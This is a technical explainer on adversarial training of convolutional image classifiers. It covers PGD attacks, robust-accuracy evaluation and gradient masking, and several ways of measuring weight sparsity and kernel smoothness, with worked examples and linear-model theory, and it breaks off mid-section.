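# Smoothness and sparsity of the weights in adversarially trained networks

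## Adversarial training and what "smooth weights" can mean

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its answer the same when its input is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. During training, the trainer alters inputs to fool the network and teaches it the right answer on the altered inputs. The method makes networks much harder to fool, though far from impossible. Its effect on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is less settled. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its usual form and reported "significantly more concentrated weights" in small adversarially trained networks that read handwritten digits. Histograms that other researchers later drew of other networks suggested the opposite, with fewer weights near zero in the robust network than in the standard one (a network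 trained on unmodified data). The findings conflict partly because the networks differ and partly because the terms are ambiguous, since "smooth" alone has at least four meanings in this literature.

### An attack on four pixels

Suppose an image has four grey pixels with brightness values of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A very simple classifier multiplies these values by the weights 2, −1, 1 and −2 and adds the results. A positive sum means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Here the sum is 0.2, so the answer is "cat".

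Darkening every pixel by 0.05 leaves the sum at 0.2, because the positive and negative weights cancel. Someone who knows the weights can instead lower the two pixels with positive weights by 0.05 and raise the two with negative weights by the same amount. Each change lowers the sum, by 0.3 in total, so it falls to −0.1 and the answer flips to "dog".

The second change is an adversarial perturbation, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The size is 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest change to any single pixel; 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length; and 0.2 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use, so it has to be stated together with a norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 permits this perturbation, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 rules out every successful attack on this image, because the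 sum can then fall by at most about 0.16.

Real images offer the attacker many more pixels. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means every colour value may move by up to 8 on the common scale from 0 to 255.

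### The objective and one step of PGD

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation from the set S that the budget allows. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data.

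For a deep network nobody has a practical formula for the inner maximum, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The input gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss and how fast the loss rises. PGD keeps only the sign, moves each pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any pixel that has left the budget to the budget's edge. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient stays positive, four steps take the value to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108.

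On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps from a random starting point near each image, then updated the weights as usual, with the attacked image in place of the clean one. By Danskin's theorem, if the perturbation is exactly the worst case, stepping the weights against the gradient of the loss there also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case, though it could still miss an isolated worse point.

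In adversarial training, the attack uses the derivative with respect to the image, and the training update uses the derivative with respect to the weights.

### Robust accuracy, and why weak attacks mislead

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the ideal version, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at the worst point within the budget. An actual attack may miss that point, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the ideal value, and a better attack can only lower it.

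Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how loose the bound can be. The table gives the accuracy of one wide network after three kinds of training. The one-step attack moves every pixel once, by the full budget of 8, in the direction of the gradient's sign.

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
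| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Testing the middle network only with the attack used to train it would have suggested that it was robust, but its accuracy against PGD was zero.

For this reason researchers now prefer a suite of attacks, most often AutoAttack, which combines four. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Square makes random changes and uses the network's output scores instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a face-recognition network whose accuracy was 88.8% under Square alone, 0.9% under one of the PGD versions, and zero overall.

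The opposite failure, where gradient attacks do badly and other attacks succeed, is more misleading. In this failure, called gradient masking, the network looks robust because the attack cannot get a useful gradient, but harmful perturbations still exist. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers for marks on voting ballots, traces one instance to limited numerical precision. Some of the networks were so confident that their outputs reached exactly 1 and 0, and the computed gradient was zero. A PGD step uses the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so the image stays unchanged. Masking can also arise from randomness or from averaging many predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a defence with both features. Attacks adapted to it cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

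If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, that is a warning sign that the gradients are unreliable. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) checks several earlier defences for this. As another precaution, *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only defences that generally have non-zero input gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. If imposing a pattern on the weights raises the PGD score, the pattern may have made the network robust, or it may only have made the gradients less useful for finding attacks.

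*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) lists 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack as the state of the art on CIFAR-10 for a network without added noise, at the 8/255 budget. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reaches 76.11% under a randomised form of AutoAttack with a network that adds noise to its input, a type that the RobustBench leaderboard excludes. On RobustBench, the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% and a standard network scores zero.

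Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with standard networks of the same or a closely related design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points. A difference in weights between a robust network and its standard counterpart could therefore, in principle, be associated with either robustness or lower clean accuracy.

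### Kernels, filters and histograms

Most networks in this literature are convolutional. They process an image in layers, and each layer passes a stack of grids, called channels, to the next. A colour photograph enters as three channels (red, green and blue), and later layers often have dozens or hundreds.

A kernel is a small grid of weights, often 3×3, that links one input channel to one output channel. The layer slides it across the input channel. At each position it multiplies the nine values underneath by the nine weights and adds up the products. Consider a kernel with these rows:

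| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

This kernel gives a sum of zero on a patch of even brightness and a large sum where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right, so it detects vertical edges. The layer produces each output channel by adding up the results from one kernel per input channel, and that set of kernels is called a filter. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 64 filters, 4,096 kernels and 36,864 weights. Many papers also use "filter" to mean a single 3×3 grid.

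Researchers draw histograms because 36,864 weights are too many to read individually. They divide the range of weight values into narrow bins and plot a bar for each bin, with its height showing the number of weights in that bin. A tall, thin peak at zero means that most weights are tiny, which is what "concentrated" usually refers to. A low, wide shape means that the weights take many different values.

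A histogram throws away position. Rearrange the nine weights of the edge detector like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new kernel has the same histogram as the edge detector, with three weights each at −1, 0 and 1. But seven of its twelve adjacent pairs differ by 2, while no adjacent pair in the edge detector differs by more than 1. The new kernel responds to fine checkerboard texture and ignores a clean vertical edge.

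### Four things called "smooth"

Kernel smoothness describes the spatial layout of the weights. A kernel is smooth when neighbouring weights inside it have similar values, so the edge detector is smoother than the checkerboard.

"Smooth" can also describe a histogram that is broad and even, with no sharp peak. Wei, Zhao and Li (2023) use it this way in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* when they report that robust networks have "sharp distributions" and standard ones "smooth distributions". This doesn't contradict the claim that adversarial training makes kernels smoother, because the two findings concern different properties. Wei and colleagues plot the average weight of each filter, while other researchers plot individual weights. A sharp peak in the filter averages does not show that the individual weights are small. The edge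 detector, for example, averages exactly zero although six of its nine weights are far from zero.

In a third use, "smooth" describes the function that the network computes, meaning that its output or loss changes slowly as the image changes. Adversarial training aims at this property directly. In the approximation that Wei and colleagues use, the worst loss within a small ℓ∞ distance ε of the image equals the ordinary loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The same arithmetic applies to the four-pixel classifier's score. The absolute values of its weights add up to 6, and 0.05 times 6 gives the drop of 0.3 that flipped the answer. Papers that check for gradient masking often plot the loss against changes in the image, and call the surface smooth when the loss rises without jumps.

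Finally, the loss may change slowly as the weights change, with the image held fixed. Researchers often call this a flat minimum or a flat loss landscape. Flatness describes how much a small change to the weights would raise the loss, not whether the weights resemble one another.

The dispute about robust weights concerns kernel smoothness and the shape of the weight histogram. Neither property determines the other, as the rearranged kernel shows, and neither determines how the function or the loss behaves. A kernel with all nine weights equal to 10 is spatially smooth, but brightening its patch by 0.05 raises its output by 4.5. A checkerboard kernel with weights of ±0.001 is jagged, but its output barely changes with the input.

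Sensitivity to the weights is also distinct from the rest. The common ReLU activation replaces negative values with zero. When it sits between two successive layers, multiplying the earlier layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the later layer's weights by ten leaves the network's output exactly the same for every image, so its robustness is unchanged. But the histograms of both layers' weights change width, and a fixed-size change to a weight in the later layer now has ten times the effect on that layer's output.

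The min–max objective contains no term for the differences between neighbouring weights or for the number of weights near zero. If adversarial training makes kernels smoother or weights sparser, it does so as a by-product of lowering the worst-case loss, and we need a separate explanation of how lowering that loss has this effect.

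## How smoothness and sparsity of weights are measured

Researchers usually compare two networks by reducing each layer's weights to a single number. There are many ways to do this, and two of them can rank the same pair of layers in opposite orders. Two 3×3 kernels show how this happens. The spike kernel has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, while the flat kernel has 1/3 in all nine places. Both have an ℓ2 norm of 1.

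### Counting small weights

The near-zero share of a layer with N weights is the fraction whose magnitude is at most some threshold τ:

$$Z_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : |w_i| \le \tau\,\}$$

The threshold is necessary because trained weights are rarely exactly zero, but the result depends on where it is set. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures and noted that a thresholded count means little unless the threshold is well chosen. With τ at 0.001, for example, the count includes a weight of 0.00099 but not one of 0.00101, even though the two are nearly equal.

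A relative threshold avoids fixing τ in advance. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, who surveyed 71 robust models, call a kernel k in a layer W sparse if

$$\max_i |k_i| \;\le\; \frac{1}{100}\,\max |W|$$

The sparsity criterion comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *CNN Filter DB* (2022). A kernel is sparse when all nine of its weights are within 1% of the layer's largest weight from zero. If the largest weight is 0.5, for example, all nine must lie within 0.005 of zero. The layer's sparsity is the share of its kernels that are sparse.

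This criterion finds kernels that contribute almost nothing, rather than individual small weights. In a layer made entirely of spike kernels, 89% of the weights are near zero, but the criterion counts none of the kernels as sparse because each contains one large weight. The threshold also depends on the largest weight in the layer, so one outlier can change it for every kernel.

Hoyer sparsity needs no threshold. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, defined it for a list x of n numbers as

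$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

H equals 1 when exactly one entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same magnitude. For the spike kernel, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are both 1, so H = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. For the flat kernel, the ℓ1 norm is 3, so H = (3 − 3)/2 = 0. Multiplying every weight by the same factor scales both norms equally and doesn't change H, which is one reason *DeepHoyer* (2019) based a penalty for neural-network weights on H.

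Hoyer sparsity measures how uneven the weights are. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) remarks that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. A layer can score high because a few weights are very large, even if not many of the others are negligible in practice. Hoyer sparsity also depends slightly on the number of weights. Listing the spike kernel's nine weights twice, to make eighteen, lowers H from 1 to 0.87 although the proportions are the same. This effect is too small to matter for layers with thousands of weights. Hurley and Rickard call the property that Hoyer sparsity fails here "cloning". Of their fifteen measures, only the Gini index, borrowed from the study of income inequality, met all six of their criteria.

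Hurley and Rickard also require that reordering the entries not change the value of a sparsity measure, so these measures, like histograms, cannot detect spatial smoothness. For example, the edge detector from the previous section and its rearranged version both have a Hoyer sparsity of 0.28.

### Differences between neighbouring weights

The simplest measure of kernel smoothness adds up the absolute differences between weights that share an edge:

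$$D(k) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}} |k_i - k_j|$$

A 3×3 kernel has twelve such pairs. A lower total means a smoother kernel. The edge detector scores 6, and its rearranged version scores 17. The flat kernel scores 0, and the spike kernel scores 4 because its centre differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours.

Published formulas differ from this one in ways that matter. Zhong, You and colleagues (2023), in *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning*, use

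$$S(k) = \sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\ \text{bordering}\ i} \left|k_j^2 - k_i^2\right|$$

This sum counts each pair twice, which is harmless. But squaring the weights first is a problem because it removes their signs. In a checkerboard kernel whose weights alternate between 1/3 and −1/3, every squared weight is 1/9, so S is 0, the best possible score, even though this is the most jagged arrangement of those magnitudes. The plain sum D is 8 for the same kernel.

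In *Hyper-Convolutions via Implicit Kernels for Medical Imaging*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead report the average Laplacian of a kernel. The Laplacian at a position is the sum of the four neighbouring weights minus four times the weight itself, so it measures how the slope changes, not the slope itself. It is zero at the centre of the edge detector because the weights there rise steadily from −1 to 1. In a 3×3 kernel only the centre has four neighbours, so the values at the other eight positions depend on what weights one assumes beyond the border.

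Another measure is how strongly neighbouring weights are correlated across all the kernels in a layer. In *Learning a smooth kernel regularizer for convolutional neural networks*, Feinman and Lake (2019) trained a small network on silhouettes twenty times and pooled the 5×5 kernels of each layer. They then fitted two bell-shaped distributions to the kernels, one that allowed correlations between weights and one that treated each weight as independent. The correlated version fitted held-out kernels far better in all three layers, with a log-likelihood of 358.5 against 144.4 in the first. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) also found strong correlations between nearby weights in the 3×3 kernels of a network trained on handwritten digits.

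Neither of these networks was adversarially trained. Ordinary training already makes kernels smoother than random numbers would be, so the right baseline for a robust network is a standard network of the same design. Weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, doesn't directly explain the smoothness because, as Feinman and Lake point out, it treats each weight as independent. It gives the spike, flat and checkerboard kernels the same penalty.

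### Gain at each spatial frequency

Smoothness matters for robustness, if it does, because of what the kernel does to fine detail in an image. The gain measures this directly. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from constant brightness through broad stripes to a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel. A kernel multiplies the strength of each pattern by a factor of its own:

$$G(u,v) = \Big|\sum_{a,b\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} k_{a,b}\; e^{-i(ua+vb)}\Big|$$

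Here a and b give a weight's position relative to the centre, and u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, which are both 0 for a constant image and both π for the one-pixel checkerboard. For the checkerboard, the formula adds the weights with alternating signs. The flat kernel therefore has a gain of 5 × 1/3 − 4 × 1/3 = 1/3 on the checkerboard, compared with 3 on a constant image.

The table shows the results for the two kernels and for the checkerboard kernel, which has 1/3 at its centre and corners. All the figures were calculated for this reference.

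| | Spike | Flat | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights equal to zero | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summed neighbour difference D | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gain on a constant image | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Gain on a one-pixel checkerboard | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |

The spike is as sparse as a non-zero kernel can be, but it passes fine detail at full strength. The flat kernel has no zeros, and it responds one ninth as strongly to a checkerboard image as to a constant one. Dense kernels aren't always smooth, though, and the checkerboard kernel is an example. A claim that adversarial training makes weights "smoother and sparser" therefore combines two properties that can conflict within a kernel, although a layer could gain both if many of its kernels shrank to zero and the rest became smooth.

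Unlike D, the gain also doesn't depend on where the 1 sits in the spike kernel. Moving the 1 from the centre to a corner halves D, from 4 to 2, because a corner has only two neighbours. But the moved kernel only shifts the image by a pixel, so its gain is still 1 at every frequency.

The squared gain of a kernel, averaged over all frequencies, equals its squared ℓ2 norm, which is 1 for all three kernels. Smoothing a kernel without changing its norm therefore lowers its gain on fine patterns and raises it on coarse ones. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the flat kernel's output by 3ε by brightening every pixel, but can change the spike's output by only ε. Whether the smoother kernel helps depends on which patterns the attack uses and what the later layers do with them.

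Wang and colleagues use the same link between smooth kernels and low gain on high frequencies, but only for the first layer. Later kernels act on the outputs of earlier layers rather than on the image, so a high frequency there does not necessarily correspond to fine detail in the image. They assess smoothness visually and report no numerical score for the kernels.

### Variety among kernels and filters

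The measures so far describe either single kernels or all the weights pooled together. Other measures describe how much the kernels or filters in a layer differ from one another, and some papers take this variety as a sign that the layer uses its capacity well.

Variety among kernel shapes is what variance entropy measures. Gavrikov and Keuper first remove the sparse kernels from a layer, write each remaining 3×3 kernel as a list of nine numbers and subtract the average kernel. Principal component analysis then finds nine perpendicular shapes from which all the kernels can be rebuilt, along with the share of the total variance, âᵢ, that each shape accounts for. The variance entropy is

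$$H_{\text{var}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{9} \hat a_i \log_{10} \hat a_i$$

The entropy ranges from 0, when a single shape accounts for everything, to log₁₀ 9 (about 0.954), when all nine contribute equally. Raising 10 to the power of the entropy gives a rough number of shapes in use, between one and nine.

Higher entropy is not always better, because kernels filled with independent random numbers score near the maximum. *CNN Filter DB* treats very high entropy as a sign of randomness and very low entropy as a sign of repetition. Entropy also does not capture which shapes the kernels have. Shuffling the nine positions in the same way in every kernel can make smooth kernels jagged without changing the entropy.

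Orthogonality compares whole filters. Gavrikov and Keuper scale each of the c filters in a layer to length 1, giving vectors f₁ to f_c, and calculate

$$O = 1 - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} |f_i\cdot f_j|$$

The score is 1 when all the filters are at right angles and 0 when they are all parallel, which would make their outputs copies of one another up to scale and sign. The useful range is narrower. In a layer with 64 input channels, each filter has 576 weights, and random vectors with that many entries are already nearly perpendicular, scoring about 0.97. In a layer of 64 filters applied to a colour image, each filter has only 27 weights, so at most 27 of the filters can be mutually perpendicular.

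Orthogonality has a clearer connection to robustness than variance entropy does, through the layer's singular values. These are the factors by which the weight matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, which limits how much the layer can enlarge a perturbation in the ℓ2 norm. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) trained networks with a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix perpendicular and of length 1. They stress that controlling the lengths alone is not enough. A matrix with 64 rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 1 if the rows are perpendicular and 8 if they are identical. The score O ignores length, so a layer can be perfectly orthogonal by this measure and still greatly enlarge perturbations.

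Effective rank summarises all the singular values at once. It comes from Roy and Vetterli, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{erank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values. The result lies between 1, when the matrix acts along a single direction, and the ordinary rank, when all the non-zero singular values are equal. For a convolutional layer, one first has to lay the weights out as a matrix, typically with one row per filter.

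Some papers report stable rank instead, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) warns that stable rank can stay close to one when one singular value is large, even if many other directions are active. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 has a stable rank of about 2 and an effective rank of about 88.

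Low rank is also distinct from sparsity. A 64×64 identity matrix is 98% zeros and has an effective rank of 64, while a matrix with the same nonzero number in every position has no zeros and an effective rank of 1. Langenberg and colleagues therefore tracked both properties during training in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). They called their sparsity measure "effective sparsity", which is easy to misread because the number falls as a matrix becomes sparser. The relationship between effective rank and robustness is not fixed either. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) associates higher effective rank with stronger robustness to injected noise, which is a different threat from an adversarial attack.

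### Why the scale of a layer is arbitrary

If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 8.0% of them lie within 0.001 of zero. Doubling every weight lowers that share to about 4.0%, but the Hoyer sparsity stays at about 0.20. These figures were calculated for this reference, not measured on a trained network. One published comparison of a matched pair of networks reports near-zero shares of 8.66% and 3.64%, and a difference in scale alone could produce a gap of about that size.

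This matters because a layer's scale can change without affecting the network's behaviour, as the ReLU example in the previous section showed. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, extend this to any number of ReLU layers without bias terms, where the positive factors applied to the layers must multiply to 1 to leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

Batch normalisation, which most of the networks in this literature use, removes even that condition. It takes the output z of one filter, subtracts its mean μ over a batch of images, divides by its standard deviation s, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

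$$\text{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + c}} + \beta$$

The constant c is tiny and only prevents division by zero. If all the filter's weights double, z, μ and s double too, and the fraction is unchanged apart from the effect of c. After training, the network uses stored values of μ and s, which must also be doubled. Doubling every filter in the layer this way makes the histogram of its weights twice as wide but doesn't change the network's answer to any image, attacked or not.

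Batch normalisation works on each output channel separately, so each filter can be rescaled by its own factor without changing the network's function. The relative criterion, Hoyer sparsity, variance entropy and effective rank stay the same when a whole layer is rescaled, but they can change when single filters are. In an extreme case, multiplying the filter that contains the layer's largest weight by 100 would make every kernel in every other filter count as sparse under the 1/100 rule, with no change in the function. The orthogonality measure avoids this problem because it first scales every filter to length 1. Scaling the filters this way before applying the other measures, or dividing D by the kernel's ℓ2 norm, removes most of the ambiguity.

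Another way to measure sparsity is to look at what the filters output. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) counts a filter as inactive if its largest activation over the training set is no more than 10⁻¹². It also uses the size of γ, the scale factor that batch normalisation applies after cancelling out the scale of the weights.

The scale of a normalised layer's weights depends largely on how the network was trained. Since the loss doesn't depend on the length of a filter's weight vector, the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to that vector. A plain gradient step therefore always lengthens the vector slightly, while weight decay shortens it. The width of the weight histogram thus depends on the learning rate, the weight decay, the number of steps and the size of the gradients. Adversarial training may well change the size of the gradients, so it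 could widen or narrow the histogram without making the weights sparser in any useful sense.

### What a fair plot reports

A weight histogram needs to be labeled with its layer, because layers differ greatly in size. A first layer with 3 input and 64 output channels has 1,728 weights in its 3×3 kernels, while a late layer with 512 of each has 2,359,296. A histogram of the whole network therefore shows almost only the weights of its late layers. The method of combining values across layers also needs to be stated, because it varies between papers. *Spectral Weight Decay* weights each matrix by its smaller dimension when it averages effective rank, whereas *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* adds up the values for four matrices.

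The plot should state the threshold τ and any normalisation, and preferably show results at more than one threshold. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity* raised its activation threshold from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ and found comparable levels of sparsity, which makes its count much easier to trust. If changing τ from 0.001 to 0.01 reverses which of two networks looks sparser, the plot does not show that either one is.

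The robust network and the standard one should be trained with the same weight decay and for the same length of time, or the caption should at least report these settings. The type of penalty matters as well as its strength. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, a penalty designed to concentrate the singular values cut a language model's mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17, while the loss on held-out text rose by only 1.10%. A training setting can therefore change a weight statistic substantially with little change in performance.

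Finally, comparing a single pair of networks cannot show whether a difference comes from adversarial training or from random initialization. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) set a good standard in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different perturbation budgets, keeping weight decay fixed and using five random seeds. They plotted the extremes as well as the mean, and reported sparsity at several thresholds and by Hoyer's formula. However, they measured the sparsity of input gradients, so their results do not settle whether the weights are sparse.

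## What theory and toy models predict about robust weights

The input gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weight vector, so a result about one is also a result about the other. In this case, theory clearly predicts that training against ℓ∞ attacks favours sparse weights and that training against ℓ2 attacks does not. In a robust network with several layers, the same reasoning applies only to the input gradient, so predictions about whether the weights should be sparse or smooth depend on other, weaker arguments.

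### A linear classifier under attack

Suppose a classifier computes w·x and answers with the sign of the result. If the correct label y is 1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the answer is right, and its size is the room left before the answer flips. A perturbation δ changes the margin to

$$y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = y\,(w\cdot x) + y\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can treat the inputs one by one. The best choice is δᵢ = −yε·sgn(wᵢ), which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. Adding up these losses gives the worst-case margin:

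$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = y\,(w\cdot x) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

When the attacker's perturbation is limited to an ℓ2 norm of ε, the best perturbation points in the direction opposite the weight vector w and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. When the limit is on the ℓ1 norm instead, the best perturbation changes only the input whose weight is largest in magnitude, which lowers the margin by ε times that magnitude.

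Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the ℓ∞ result to write out adversarial training for logistic regression, a linear classifier with the loss log(1 + e^(−margin)). The training objective becomes

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x)\,+\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\Big)$$

A single step along the gradient's sign finds the exact worst case here, so PGD is unnecessary.

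The following example compares two classifiers. One relies on a single strong input, and the other adds up 100 weak ones.

| | One strong input | 100 weak inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and value of each input | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Clean margin | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm of w | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 norm of w | 1 | 10 |
| Worst margin, ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Worst margin, ℓ2 budget of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
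| Worst margin, ℓ1 budget of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The ℓ∞ attacker can lower all 100 weak inputs by 0.1, which cancels their signal. The ℓ2 attacker can lower each by only 0.01, because 100 changes of that size have a Euclidean length of 0.1. Against an ℓ1 attacker, spreading out the weights is slightly better. The sparsity prediction therefore depends on the norm, and a paper that reports sparse weights "after adversarial training" has to state which norm it used.

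The ℓ1 penalty also explains why some weights should go to exactly zero. It pushes every non-zero weight toward zero with the same force, ε, however small the weight is. An ℓ2 penalty pushes wᵢ toward zero with force ε|wᵢ|/‖w‖₂, which weakens as the weight shrinks, so small weights stay small but non-zero.

Several papers on linear models link ℓ∞ adversarial training to sparse weights. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that training against ℓ∞ attacks produces a sparse solution, and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) relates adversarial training to the square-root Lasso, a standard method for sparse regression. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024), an ℓ∞ budget can help identify which coefficients are truly zero as the amount of data grows, while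 other budgets cannot. For classifiers, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) finds that accuracy under a one-step ℓ∞ attack depends on ε‖w‖₁, but that its ℓ2 measure of robustness seems unrelated to sparsity.

### What training does to the weights

The formula for the margin shows which weights are best, but training might not find them. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out what one training step does to a single weight on average. They define the strength aᵢ of an input as the average of y·xᵢ, which is large when the input reliably agrees with the label. For a non-zero weight, the average change in its magnitude satisfies

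$$\overline{\Delta w_i} \;\le\; \overline{g'}\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where g′ is the slope of the loss, averaged over the data, and is the same for every weight. If the strength is below ε, the right-hand side is negative and the weight shrinks. In the example above, the weak inputs have a strength of 0.1 and the strong one has a strength of 1. With a budget of 0.2, the weak weights would shrink on average and the strong one could still grow.

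The proof assumes that the inputs are independent given the label, but neighbouring pixels are not. It also covers only one step of training.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that gradient descent with any constant step size on the adversarial logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest worst-case margin among weight vectors of length 1. The proof requires that some linear classifier gets every training point right under attack. Earlier work had shown this convergence only for step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

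One example of the speed of convergence uses two data points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled 1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/4. Standard training converges to the direction (2, 1), which uses both inputs. Under attack, the second input of the first point can fall to zero, so the best direction for a robust classifier is (1, 0), which ignores the second input.

The weights approach their final direction very slowly, however. After t steps the remaining distance is about ln ln t / ln t, which is still roughly 0.19 after a million steps. The second weight would then be almost a fifth of the first, and no weights would be counted as near zero.

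The weight vector also grows longer throughout training, because longer weights raise the margins and lower the loss. In this example, the best worst-case margin for a vector of length 1 is 0.25, compared with 0.56 for standard training without an attack. The robust classifier therefore needs a vector more than twice as long to reach a similar loss. Its direction is sparser but its weights are larger, so a histogram of the raw values could look wider.

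Even for a linear classifier, adversarial training differs slightly from adding an ℓ1 penalty to the loss. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the term ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the loss, so it has almost no effect on examples with a large margin, where the loss is almost flat. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty shrinks the weights regardless of the margin. If all the input features are weak relative to the perturbation budget ε, no good sparse solution exists, and adversarial training only makes the classifier fit the data worse.

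### Why several layers break the link

Over a very small distance, a deep network's loss is nearly linear in the image, so the input gradient takes the place of w. The approximation given earlier for ℓ∞ budgets extends to other norms:

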